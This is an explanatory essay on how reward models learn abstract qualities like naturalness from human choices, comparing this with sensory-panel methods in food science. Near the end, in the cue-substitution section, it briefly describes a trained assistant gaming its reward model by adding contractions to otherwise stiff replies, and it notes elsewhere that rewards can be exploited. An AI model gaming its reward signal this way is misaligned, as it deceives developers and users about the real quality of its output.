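# Teaching reward models abstract qualities: lessons from sensory panels

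## Reward models, sensory panels and what makes a quality abstract

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, usually a language model. Developers train it on judgements by people or AI systems about which outputs are better, then use its scores to train the other model further. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the method is useful because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

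Some of the qualities that people judge in this way are easy to measure, such as the length of an answer, which only requires counting words. To judge a more abstract quality, such as helpfulness or the naturalness of a voice, a person has to weigh several features together, and no agreed instrument measures the result. If reward models learn these abstract qualities less reliably, that is a problem, because they are the reason developers use human judgement.

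Food scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. They train panels of people to turn impressions such as "buttery" into scores that other people can reproduce. We don't yet know whether their methods would also improve the data used to train reward models.

### How a reward model learns from choices

Suppose a company wants its customer-support chat assistant to write more natural replies. (This running example and all its figures are invented.) A customer asks where a parcel is. Reply A reads "Sorry about that! It left the depot this morning, so you should have it tomorrow." Reply B reads "We apologise for any inconvenience. Your parcel is currently in transit." An assessor (a person who scores or compares samples) picks A as the more natural. Thousands of such choices make up the training data.

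The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and reply into one number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it from the assumption that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. The probability that an assessor prefers A to B is then

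P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Say that partway through training the model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

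Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the assessor's choice. If the assessor picked A, this loss is 0.31. If the assessor picked B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as large. With enough comparisons of the same kind, the gap between the scores settles where the predicted share of wins matches the observed share. When assessors split evenly, the gap shrinks to zero. Those choices alone don't show whether the two replies are equally natural or half the assessors meant something different by "natural".

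Assessors can also give ratings. In an example from Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, an annotator rates a sentence about Paris 4 out of 5. Shown two answers about Paris, the annotator says that the longer one is better. A rating scale should mean the same thing for every prompt, so the assessor has to keep a steady idea of what a 4 looks like. Choosing between two responses doesn't require this, but it only establishes which one is better, and both may be bad.

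Some interfaces combine rating and choosing in a graded choice, with five points from "A much better" to "B much better" and a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points and no tie. Developers usually reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. They can also turn ratings into choices. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, paired the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one. Both conversions lose most of the information about how strong the preference was.

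The reason for the preference is lost too, because the training data contain only the assessor's choice. Reply A in the illustration is more specific than B, less formal and four words longer, and it has an exclamation mark. The assessor made a holistic judgement, one overall choice that takes in everything they noticed, so any of these differences might have decided it.

### Four things that "abstract" can mean

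The word "abstract" conflates at least four properties, so it helps to clarify what makes a quality abstract before testing whether abstract qualities are harder to learn.

**Combining several features.** *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) divides the criteria researchers use to evaluate language systems into those that rest on countable errors, such as spelling, and "goodness" criteria, such as fluency. A perfectly spelled text is one with no misspellings, but nobody can define a maximally fluent text this way, because a text with no stumbles might still improve with a different word. People who judge goodness typically take many factors into account "without naming or distinguishing them". *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that such factors can be named. It splits the naturalness of synthetic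 speech into ten dimensions, including whether the stress falls on the right syllable and whether the emotional tone fits the content.

A quality can be abstract because it lacks an outside measure. The intelligibility of synthetic speech has a reasonable proxy, which is the number of words a listener gets wrong when transcribing it. Shirali-Shahreza and Penn (2023), in *Better Replacement for TTS Naturalness Evaluation*, contrast this with naturalness, which they call far less well defined. Lacking a measure is different from having many features. Readability, for example, depends on both word length and sentence length, yet the Flesch formulas compute a readability score from the text alone.

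Output length is easy to count, but whether 80 words is good depends on the task. Belz and colleagues therefore put length among the criteria where either end of the scale may be better. They argue that nobody can even judge the naturalness of an utterance without knowing its situation. For example, "Is your bank account overdrawn" is good English but bizarre in the middle of a recipe.

**Expressing liking.** Some judgements describe the sample, while others report how the assessor feels about it. *The Human Takes It All*, a study of how people rate synthetic voices, found that neither human-likeness nor naturalness predicted how much listeners liked a voice. The study used only three voices, so it is weak evidence about voices in general, but it is a reason to ask separately whether a voice is natural and whether it is pleasant.

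Four familiar qualities fall in rather different places:

| Quality | Combines several features? | Lacks an outside measure? | Depends on context? | Expresses liking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No | No, anyone can count words | Only when the question is whether the length is right | No |
| Speech rate | No | No, software can count syllables per second | Only when the question is whether the pace is right | No |
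| Helpfulness | Yes | Partly, since one can check whether the user finished the task | Yes | Partly, if it means that the user was satisfied |
| Naturalness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily, though assessors may answer as if it did |

Helpfulness is the hardest quality to place in the table because "helpful" could mean either how quickly users complete a task or how satisfied they are, which Belz and colleagues list as separate criteria. A small change in the question can move a quality across the table. Speech rate can be measured, but Bamgbose and colleagues asked their assessors to judge whether the pace suited the context.

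People also use the names of qualities inconsistently. Howcroft and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, found more than 200 terms for aspects of quality in evaluations of generated text. Belz and colleagues report that these terms covered 71 distinct criteria when grouped by what each evaluation assessed. For example, one evaluation of "naturalness" asked whether a native speaker could have produced the utterance, which is a question about native-speaker likeness.

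Listeners disagree about what "naturalness" means as much as researchers do. Shirali-Shahreza (2023), in *How Should We Define Voice Naturalness*, ran a typical listening test and found that participants had defined the word in different and sometimes contradictory ways. Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025), in *What is Naturalness?*, distinguish two main readings, human-likeness and appropriateness. Two assessors using different readings could both answer the question as asked and still disagree about the chat replies in the illustration. Human support agents routinely write sentences like Reply B, so an assessor who goes by human-likeness has little to object to. An assessor who goes by appropriateness may find it stiff and evasive for a worried customer.

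### What sensory scientists ask, and whom

Sensory science studies how people perceive products through the senses. It uses people as "instruments", in the words of *A taste of cell-cultured meat*, a review of tasting studies. Chemical instruments can't simply replace them. No single compound reproduces the flavour of butter, as Chambers and Koppel (2013) note in *Associations of Volatile Compounds with Sensory Aroma and Flavor*, and compounds also interact. In one experiment, trained assessors found nothing "beany" in hexanal or *trans*-2-nonanal alone, but a mixture with 10 parts per million of each did smell beany. Like naturalness, flavour combines features and lacks a good outside measure. Chambers and Koppel recommend describing butter through more specific characteristics, such as waxy, fatty or coconut-like. A lexicon is an agreed list of such attributes, with definitions and reference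 examples.

Sensory science has two basic kinds of test, analytical and affective, as Stone (2018) explains in *Example food*. In analytical tests, assessors judge what a product is like. These include discrimination tests, which establish whether assessors can tell two products apart, and descriptive tests, in which trained assessors score the strength of each attribute separately. Discrimination is often measured with d-prime, the distance between the products in units of perceptual noise. In affective tests, ordinary consumers say whether they like a product or which one they prefer.

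Neither kind of test can replace the other. According to *Application of Sensory Descriptive Analysis and Consumer Studies*, a review of work on traditional foods, researchers who used only descriptive panels could not determine which attributes mattered to consumers, while those who used only consumers learned what people preferred but could not show why. By this division, "Which reply is better?" is close to an affective question. "Which reply is more natural?" looks analytical, but an untrained assessor may well answer it by picking the reply they like.

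The two kinds of test also need different numbers of people. Stone recommends 20 to 30 for discrimination, 10 to 12 for description and 75 to 100 for affective tests. Other guidance is similar. *Preferred Attribute Elicitation (PAE) in the Sensory Descriptive Analysis of Foods* (da Silva, Magnani and colleagues, 2025) gives 8 to 12 as normal for a descriptive panel, and the standard ISO 11136, which *Ancient Wheats* cites, recommends at least 60 consumers for tests of liking. Panel sizes vary more in practice, and the review of traditional foods found descriptive panels of 5 to 19 people. A descriptive panel can be small because its members repeat their judgements. In one wine test that Stone describes, 12 assessors scored every wine four times, which gave 48 values per attribute. Repetition can't make up for a small sample in a test of liking, because tastes really do differ and the sample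 has to represent the people who will buy the product.

Da Silva and colleagues trace how descriptive analysis took its present form over about three decades. In the Flavor Profile of the 1950s, a panel under a trained leader used agreed terms and a non-numerical scale to describe products, and settled the result by consensus. The Texture Profile Method of the early 1960s added standardised scales and had assessors judge texture in the order they perceived it, starting with the first bite.

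Quantitative Descriptive Analysis (QDA) followed in the early 1970s. Its panels still agree on the attributes together, but each assessor then scores alone by marking a point on a line, which makes ordinary statistics possible. QDA focuses on relative differences between products because people are good at comparing but poor at judging absolute values. The Spectrum method, from the late 1970s, instead uses an absolute scale from 0 to 15 in steps of a tenth. *The Challenge of Measuring Sweet Taste in Food Ingredients and Products* describes how Spectrum panels tie points on that scale to documented reference samples. Sensory scientists have thus faced a version of the choice between ratings and comparisons in preference data for about fifty years, and they still use both methods.

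The analogy between sensory panels and the people who label data for reward models could fail. A panel leader can put a physical reference for "waxy" on the table, while the naturalness of a chat reply depends on its meaning and on what the customer just wrote. A sensory panel also only has to score the products in front of it, whereas a reward model has to score replies that no assessor has seen. Cleaner scores from assessors may therefore not produce a better model, and only experiments on reward models can show whether they do.

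### Kappa and alpha

Both fields need to know how far assessors agree, and the raw percentage of matching answers is misleading because some matches happen by luck. Kappa, in the version for two assessors that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two assessors in the illustration each sort the same 100 replies into natural and unnatural, and agree on 80. If each calls half of the replies natural, they would agree on about 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6. If each calls 90 of them natural, they would agree on about 82 by chance, so agreeing on 80 gives a kappa of about −0.1, slightly worse than chance.

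Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of assessors, even when some scores are missing. On a rating scale, it can also treat a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5. Klaus Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

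Bamgbose and colleagues had three professional linguists mark each of ten speech dimensions as flawless or not. Agreement (alpha) was 0.82 for stress on the right syllable and 0.46 for expressiveness, and the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. That fits the idea that people agree more readily about narrow, concrete properties. The linguists also agreed fairly well (0.71) on whether the speech rate was appropriate, so raters can agree on a property even when it depends on context. All these figures are probably inflated, because the researchers inserted errors on purpose and, when trimming the dataset, prioritized recordings on which the linguists agreed.

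Assessors can also agree without judging the intended quality. If two people asked to pick the more "natural" chat reply both judge by length and always pick the longer one, they will agree perfectly.

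## Checking whether an abstract quality is really learned less well

Researchers use three easily confused measurements to argue that reward models learn abstract qualities less well. Agreement is how often people give the same answer. Accuracy is how often a model gives the same answer as the people who labelled the data. The ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach on those labels, given how much the people disagree. A model with low accuracy may have learned a quality badly, or its accuracy may be close to a low ceiling.

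### Agreement, accuracy and the ceiling

The ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which two people agree. Suppose that for every pair of chat replies in the illustration, 80% of assessors would call the same reply more natural. Two assessors then agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the reply most assessors prefer matches a single assessor 80% of the time.

For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 69 trained annotators compare the naturalness of 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech clips. Leaving out ties, two annotators picked the same clip as more natural 69.0% of the time, which is similar to the agreement in well-known preference datasets for text and images. The researchers then trained two reward models on the data. A scalar model, which gives only a score, was 72.7% accurate, and a generative model, which writes out its reasoning before scoring, was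 77.2% accurate.

The figures for the models and for people come from different pairs, so they don't show that the models judge naturalness better than people do. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 pairs where all the annotators had agreed, so human agreement on that set is necessarily 100%. The 69.0% covers all pairs with a clear preference, including those that split the annotators.

Accuracy also depends on whose answers count as correct. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for speech with several speakers, compared an automated judge with people on six dimensions. The judge's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 65% to 73%. Its agreement with the most common human answer was higher on every dimension, ranging from 66% to 82%. The most common answer is less noisy than any one person's, and the second comparison also left out cases where no two annotators agreed.

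For the same reason, agreement between human raters is an imperfect estimate of the ceiling. *GSRM* (2026), which describes a reward model for speech, lists the consistency between human raters as the "oracle" for comparing predictors of naturalness. That consistency is a useful yardstick, but it is too low as a ceiling if the predictor's target is an average over several raters.

Even accuracy measures only part of what a reward model has to learn, because it is usually calculated by comparing replies to the same prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained otherwise identical small models on helpfulness ratings, with and without information about the average rating for each prompt. The model without this information picked the better of two replies slightly more often (76.1% versus 75.3%). But people had rated its top 30% of replies across all prompts about 0.12 points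 lower than the other model's, on a scale from 0 to 4.

### Reward models on creative and everyday writing

The most striking evidence for the premise comes from *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese). The benchmark is meant to test whether reward models can still pick the text that people preferred when neither text is objectively worse.

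Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of them because they had serious grammatical errors, had factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored texts on a four-point scale from "elementary" to "creative". A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length.

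Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Reward models have reached 95% on RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasises safety, facts and following instructions. The 81.8% that the paper reports for generative reward models is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The three generative models averaged about 65% across English and Chinese, and the weakest scored 50.3% in Chinese.

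One model reached 81.8%, so the English labels must be consistent enough to allow at least that accuracy, and disagreement among the annotators can't explain why most scalar models scored near 50%. It is less clear that the successful model recognised creativity, because length may have remained a usable clue. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones (standard deviations of 1,802 and 593), which would be impossible if the two texts in each pair were close in length.

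Scores also varied among the scalar models. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, far above chance for 1,200 pairs. Two other scalar models have the same English scores as each other in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, although removing one of them only raises the average to 53.5%. One of the two, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure on fiction is not very surprising. Fourteen general language models used as judges averaged 53.9%, but they date from 2025, and current models may do better.

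Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, found a milder version of the same pattern. They built DailyBench, a set of 522 everyday subjective requests, but measured reward models' accuracy on separate pairs from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote. Seven reward models scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on these pairs. The same models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which is mostly about correctness, safety and following instructions. Most of RewardBench 2 involves picking the best of four responses, so guessing gives 25% there and 50% on the LMArena pairs, which means that the models did worse on the subjective pairs, relative to guessing, than the percentages suggest.

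Here the ceiling may be the main problem. Each pair has only one user's vote, and users seem to want different things. Some prefer long, detailed answers, for example, and others prefer short ones. A reward model given only the request and the responses can't identify which kind of user voted. When two annotators re-examined 50 of the pairs, they found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them. Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o write possible reasons for preferring each response, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the reasons into two groups. The groups bore almost no relation to whether a reason favoured the winner or the loser.

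Jia and colleagues then trained reward models that receive a written criterion along with the two responses. Accuracy rose to 97.27%. This result is partly circular, because GPT-4o had written each criterion to fit one of the two responses. But it suggests that the models could judge the responses when given the standard to apply.

### What speech evaluators notice

Bamgbose and colleagues' study of synthetic speech is a more detailed test, because it measures both people and models on each of its ten dimensions of naturalness. The final dataset has 860 utterances, half of them flawed on the dimension being tested. The researchers created flaws by misplacing the stress in phonetic spellings, speeding up or slowing down recordings, and having a speech system use a euphoric voice to read a sentence about a dog's death.

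At first, the three linguists used a three-point scale for five of the dimensions. They could not reliably tell slight errors from severe ones, so the researchers reduced every scale to "error" or "no error". Even then, a majority of the linguists heard nothing wrong in 239 of the 741 samples with a planted error (32.3%). They reported errors in only 3.5% of the clean samples.

Bamgbose and colleagues compared the linguists' labels with scores from four speech-quality predictors and four audio language models used as judges. The predictors estimate the average rating that listeners would give a clip, and together they produce eight scores. The last column of the table below shows Kendall's tau, a correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

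| Dimension | Agreement among linguists (alpha) | Planted errors that linguists missed | Predictor scores that tracked the linguists' labels (of 8) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked about overall naturalness (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress on the right syllable | 0.82 | 38% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Correct speech sounds | 0.77 | 21% | 0 | 0.41 |
| Phrase boundaries | 0.73 | 22% | 0 | 0.28 |
| Consistent speaker identity | 0.71 | 48% | 0 | 0.25 |
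| Physically plausible voice | 0.71 | 27% | 7 | 0.24 |
| Appropriate speech rate | 0.71 | 27% | 5 | 0.12 |
| Emphasis on the right words | 0.66 | 33% | 2 | 0.23 |
| Appropriate emotion | 0.60 | 46% | 0 | 0.26 |
| Intonation | 0.47 | 40% | 3 | 0.08 |
| Expressiveness | 0.46 | 29% | 6 | 0.17 |

The speech-quality predictors did not score highest in the top rows, as they would have if models learned best what people agree on. None of them tracked misplaced syllable stress, on which the linguists agreed most, while six of the eight scores tracked expressiveness, on which the linguists agreed least. Bamgbose and colleagues say this is because such predictors were first developed to assess telephone calls, where the usual problem was a distorted signal. The researchers had also created the expressiveness errors by manipulating pitch, loudness and vowel length, so the predictors may have detected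 the processing instead of the flat delivery.

The audio judges, by contrast, were best at noticing wrong sounds and wrong stress. Their performance depended heavily on the prompt, and the researchers tried four, each with and without a transcript of the intended words:

- **One score for naturalness, with no further guidance.** Gemini 3.5 Flash tracked five of the ten dimensions when it had the transcript and none without it. The other models tracked three at most.
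- **One overall score, after a description of all ten dimensions.** Without a transcript, Gemini's correlation with the labels for syllable stress rose from 0.08 to 0.44. The model could already detect these errors, but the word "naturalness" had not prompted it to look for them.
- **Ten separate scores in a single answer.** Two of the four models gave nearly every clip the top mark on nearly every dimension. A constant score has no correlation with anything, so most of their results are undefined.
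- **One dimension at a time.** The results remained patchy. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on emotion (0.46 with a transcript), but several models still gave identical scores to every clip on some dimensions.

Individual results need some caution, because each prompt produced 80 comparisons and about four of those would look significant by chance. The collapse to identical scores is harder to attribute to chance, since it affected whole models.

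Disagreement among the linguists probably also hid some of the evaluators' ability. When Bamgbose and colleagues kept only the 516 utterances on which all three linguists agreed, the best predictor's correlation for expressiveness rose from 0.42 to 0.67. The errors in those utterances may simply have been more obvious, but the rise would also be expected if noisy labels had been lowering the correlation.

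This is weaker evidence about reward models than it looks, because nobody trained these evaluators on the linguists' labels. The study shows which errors existing systems detect, but not whether a reward model trained on labels for expressiveness would learn it well.

### Abstract qualities that people agree on

Several datasets contradict the premise, at least for agreement among people. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people rate responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, raters agreed more on helpfulness than on verbosity. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of a single rating at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.44 for verbosity, where 1 is perfect.

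The raters judged more than word count, though. A judge prompt in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) describes verbosity as the amount of detail "relative to what is asked for".

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, report an even larger reversal. Their dataset, CHARM-100, contains 100 chatbot conversations with labels for six criteria. A language model wrote the conversations, and the labels date from the same process. To check the labels, a second round of annotation covered 50 of the conversations without access to the first labels. The kappas between the two sets were:

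| Criterion | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.870 |
| Satisfaction | 0.781 |
| Helpfulness | 0.777 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.622 |
| Specificity | 0.565 |
| Response length | 0.506 |

The most abstract criteria have the highest kappas and length has the lowest, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not calculate all the kappas the same way. For criteria with ordered levels, including naturalness, they used a version that counts near misses as small disagreements. On a four-point scale, being one level out counts a ninth as much as being three levels out. Response length had three unordered options ("too brief", "too verbose" and "just right"), and every mismatch counted in full. The samples are also small, and they warn that the check does not fully measure agreement between people.

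The choice of measure matters just as much for models, because it can change which quality looks harder to judge. On all 100 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the right label for naturalness 58% of the time and for response length 81% of the time, which suggests that naturalness is harder. But its kappa was higher for naturalness (0.72) than for length (0.55). Most of the responses were "just right" in length, so a judge could get a high percentage without noticing the exceptions. Gemini identified only 2 of the 14 responses that were too verbose.

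Intonation is also a problem for the premise, because it has a physical measure but the linguists' agreement on it was only 0.47. Software can measure the pitch of a voice at every moment, and Bamgbose and colleagues created their intonation errors by altering this pitch curve. But measuring the pitch doesn't settle whether it suits the sentence. The linguists agreed much more on speech rate, which is also measurable, so having a physical measure doesn't predict agreement very well.

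### What explains the pattern better

A clean test of whether abstract qualities are learned less well would train the same reward model on an abstract attribute and a concrete one, with equally reliable labels and differences of similar size. None of these studies did that. Their results are easier to explain by whether people share a standard, how large the differences are, and whether one attribute influences judgements of another.

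SpeechJudge shows how much agreement can vary even when annotators judge the same quality. For ordinary speech, they agreed 74.4% of the time on Chinese clips and 61.7% of the time on English ones, though the guidelines for naturalness were the same in both languages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the annotators' language background, since most were native speakers of Mandarin with English as a second language.

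The reward models had the same weakness. The generative model was 85.4% accurate when both the reference voice and the text were Chinese, and 69.8% accurate when both were English. Noisy test labels can't explain this gap, because the annotators had agreed unanimously on every test pair, but noisier training labels for English could. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the English clips were better, which would have left smaller differences to detect.

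People disagree even about concrete attributes when the samples are similar. Assessors shown chat replies of 80 and 82 words would often disagree about which is longer if they didn't count. The conversations in CHARM-100 were meant to cover the whole range from robotic to very natural, so high agreement on naturalness is less surprising. In HelpSteer2, the reliability of coherence ratings was only 0.26, perhaps because nearly all the responses were coherent and the raters had little to tell apart.

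This is also the main difficulty in interpreting WritingPreferenceBench. Filtering out errors made the remaining differences more subjective and probably smaller. The fall from 95% to 52.7% could reflect either change. Separating them would require pairs that differ only in some concrete attribute, by an amount that people find as hard to notice as the benchmark's remaining differences.

**Halo between attributes.** The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression, or of one striking attribute, to influence judgements of other attributes. If assessors share a halo, it can inflate their agreement.

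Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such links in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. They measured 12 text features. Among responses to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with the ratings, and an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 extra points. People also saw longer responses as more factual and informative, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful. These last associations were weak, and longer responses may really contain more information, so this may not all be halo.

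People also distinguished between attributes. Models that did well on one attribute tended to do well on the others, but after Chen and colleagues removed this common factor, people who cared more about an attribute still favoured models that others had rated highly on it. The linguists in Bamgbose and colleagues' study also judged most dimensions separately, with some exceptions. For example, they often marked clips with the wrong emotion as wrong in expressiveness too, though both labels may have been correct.

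Zhang and colleagues noticed a halo effect in their annotations. When one clip was much easier to understand than the other, annotators tended to prefer it, even though the question was about naturalness. The team therefore removed pairs with a large gap in intelligibility before training their reward models, which cut the dataset from 79,000 pairs to 44,000.

Removing this one influence did not guarantee that the models learned naturalness in general. Zhang and colleagues also paired recordings of two voice actors with clones of their voices from a commercial system that was not in the training data. The scalar reward model picked the human recording 50.4% of the time, and the generative one 62.4%. No listeners confirmed that the recordings sounded more natural, so the clones may have sounded just as natural. Software for detecting fake audio could still tell them apart at least 98% of the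 time, but it did no better than chance at predicting which of two synthetic clips people found more natural.

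## Finding out why a holistic label teaches a model less

There are at least four possible reasons why a reward model learns an attribute badly from holistic choices. The attribute may have been only a small part of each choice (dilution). Assessors may have judged something easier to notice instead (cue substitution). They may have perceived the replies in the same way but cared about different things (different weights). Or a general impression may have influenced everything they reported (halo). The near-chance scores on WritingPreferenceBench are compatible with any of these. More labels of the same kind help with dilution but do little about the other three, so it is worth identifying the cause before paying for more.

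### Dilution

Suppose that four attributes contribute equally to naturalness in the illustration: everyday wording, warmth, specificity and fit with what the customer wrote. A holistic choice between two replies then depends on all four. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) works out how much such a choice reveals about any one of them. The paper deals with rubric criteria and a judge model, but the mathematics is the same for attributes and human assessors.

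Let d be the difference between two replies in everyday wording. If assessors answer a direct question about wording, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that they pick the first reply:

p_direct = sigmoid(b × d)

Here b is the assessors' sensitivity to differences. In a holistic choice, wording has only a weight w, and the other attributes together contribute some amount z:

p_holistic = sigmoid(b × (w × d + z))

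Statisticians measure how much a choice reveals about d with a quantity called Fisher information. To calculate it, they take the rate at which the choice probability p changes with d, square it, and divide by the variance of the choice, p(1 − p). The slope of a sigmoid is itself p(1 − p), so the rate of change is b × p(1 − p) for the direct question and b × w × p(1 − p) for the holistic one. That gives

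information (direct) = b² × p_direct(1 − p_direct)

information (holistic) = b² × w² × p_holistic(1 − p_holistic)

If the two choice probabilities are equal, everything cancels except w². With a weight of 0.25, a holistic choice carries 1/16 as much information about wording as a direct choice.

For example, suppose a difference in wording moves the direct choice from 50% to 60%. If the other attributes are balanced, the same difference moves the holistic choice only to 52.5%, a quarter of the shift. The number of choices needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to its square, so the holistic label needs about 16 times as many. For a gap of two standard errors, telling 60% from an even split takes about 100 choices, and telling 52.5% from an even split takes about 1,600.

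The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Equal sensitivity.** The derivation uses the same b for both questions. If assessors were twice as sensitive when judging holistically, the fraction would be 1/4.
- **Fixed weights that add up.** Real assessors may ignore warmth completely once a reply gets the facts wrong.
- **A known contribution from the other attributes.** The label doesn't show how much of the choice was due to z, so the formula is too kind to holistic choices, as Motwani and colleagues point out.
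- **Equal choice probabilities.** When a difference is so obvious that 95% of assessors give the same direct answer, another direct answer adds little. A holistic choice that splits evenly would then carry about a third as much information, not a sixteenth.

The factor of 16 also overstates the saving, because asking about all four attributes takes four questions. With a fixed number of questions, each attribute gets a quarter of them, and the advantage shrinks to a factor of four. If the developer only wants to estimate the overall verdict, asking separately has no advantage, because under the same assumptions, and with known weights, combining the separate answers is exactly as precise as using all the questions for holistic choices. Dilution is therefore a reason to ask separately when a developer needs to know about the attributes themselves, for example to find out why the assistant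 sounds stiff, but it doesn't make holistic labels a bad measure of the overall verdict.

Motwani and colleagues also used criteria one at a time when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write better fiction. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compared every pair on one criterion at a time. They started with one criterion, whether the story addressed the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion always had half the total weight. Three annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories, preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

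Their other training runs help show where the improvement came from. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original on FictionBench, a fiction benchmark with a stronger judge model.

| | Judge scores each story separately | Judge compares two stories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric at once | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria added one at a time | 55.7% | 73.9% |

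Most of the improvement came from having the judge compare stories instead of scoring them. Introducing the criteria one at a time added 4.3 points when the judge compared stories and nothing when it scored them. Each benchmark run used only 40 pairs of stories, so that gain could be due to chance.

Separate criteria helped more on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. With scores instead of comparisons, the whole rubric improved on the original model by 8.3%, and criteria added one at a time improved on it by 13.4%. Adding comparisons raised the second figure only to 14.6%. On the subset of criteria that several medical professionals had validated, the three improvements were 7.5%, 23.9% and 25.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether a response lists the side effects of a treatment, are easy enough to verify that a judge can score them reliably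 without a comparison.

None of these runs isolates the effect of dilution, because adding criteria one at a time also keeps changing what the model is rewarded for, which makes the reward harder to exploit. None of them involved training a reward model on people's choices either. The results are compatible with the derivation but don't test it.

To check for dilution, a practitioner can take a few hundred pairs that already have holistic labels and ask assessors directly about one attribute. If the assessors agree with each other but their answers only weakly predict the holistic choices, the attribute probably had little weight in those choices. Another sign of dilution is that the reward model's errors on the attribute keep shrinking as holistic data are added. If assessors can't agree on the direct question, the problem is something other than dilution.

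### Cue substitution

Assessors can answer a question about one attribute by judging another that is easier to perceive. Zahn, Hoppert and colleagues (2013), in *Dairy-Based Emulsions*, gave 15 trained assessors pairs of emulsions made from oil and skimmed milk, and asked which had more fat. The assessors could reliably detect a difference of about 4 grams per 100 grams. But fat also makes an emulsion thicker. When the researchers kept the thickness constant in an earlier study, by adding varying amounts of a gum, assessors needed a difference of about 14 grams to detect it reliably.

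Zahn and colleagues concluded that their assessors had used viscosity to decide. Two other results support this. The assessors couldn't reliably tell which of two equally thick emulsions was fattier, even when one contained 25% fat and the other 1%, but 30 answers would only have revealed a fairly large effect. Also, people often detect differences in proportion to the starting level, and the smallest noticeable difference was a nearly constant fraction of the viscosity (22% and 24% at two levels of fat) but not of the fat content (81% and 29%), as one would expect if the assessors were judging thickness.

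These assessors had all passed standard sensory training with a score of at least 85%, so training had not prevented the substitution. It also had not given them a common name for what they perceived. In another test, the researchers varied only the gum and let each assessor choose the word that best described the differences. Five chose persistence in the mouth, four viscosity, four creaminess and two mouthfeel, but the panel as a whole put the samples in the right order of thickness. Four attributes on a list can therefore all describe the same perception.

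The choice of word still mattered. The assessors noticed differences about 25% smaller when asked about creaminess than when asked about fat. Creaminess depends on both fat and viscosity, so it was probably closer to what they could taste.

Psychologists use the lens model to describe this kind of inference. A judge who can't observe a quality, such as fat content, infers it from cues they can observe. In this model, how well a cue indicates the quality is separate from how much weight the judge gives it. Thickness is normally a good cue to fat, and it only fails when someone adds gum.

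A reward model trained on such judgements learns how much weight people give each cue. In the illustration, contractions such as "it's" might be a good cue to naturalness, because agents who write naturally tend to use them. Once the company trains its assistant to get high scores, the assistant can add contractions to replies that are otherwise as stiff as before, which is much like adding gum to skimmed milk.

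**Cues in ratings of language models.** Chen and colleagues examined these relations in detail by reanalysing PRISM. Before using any model, PRISM participants rated how important attributes such as being factual, safe or creative were to them. They then held a median of six conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer. After the conversation, the participant rated their favourite of these first answers on seven of the attributes and explained why they chose it.

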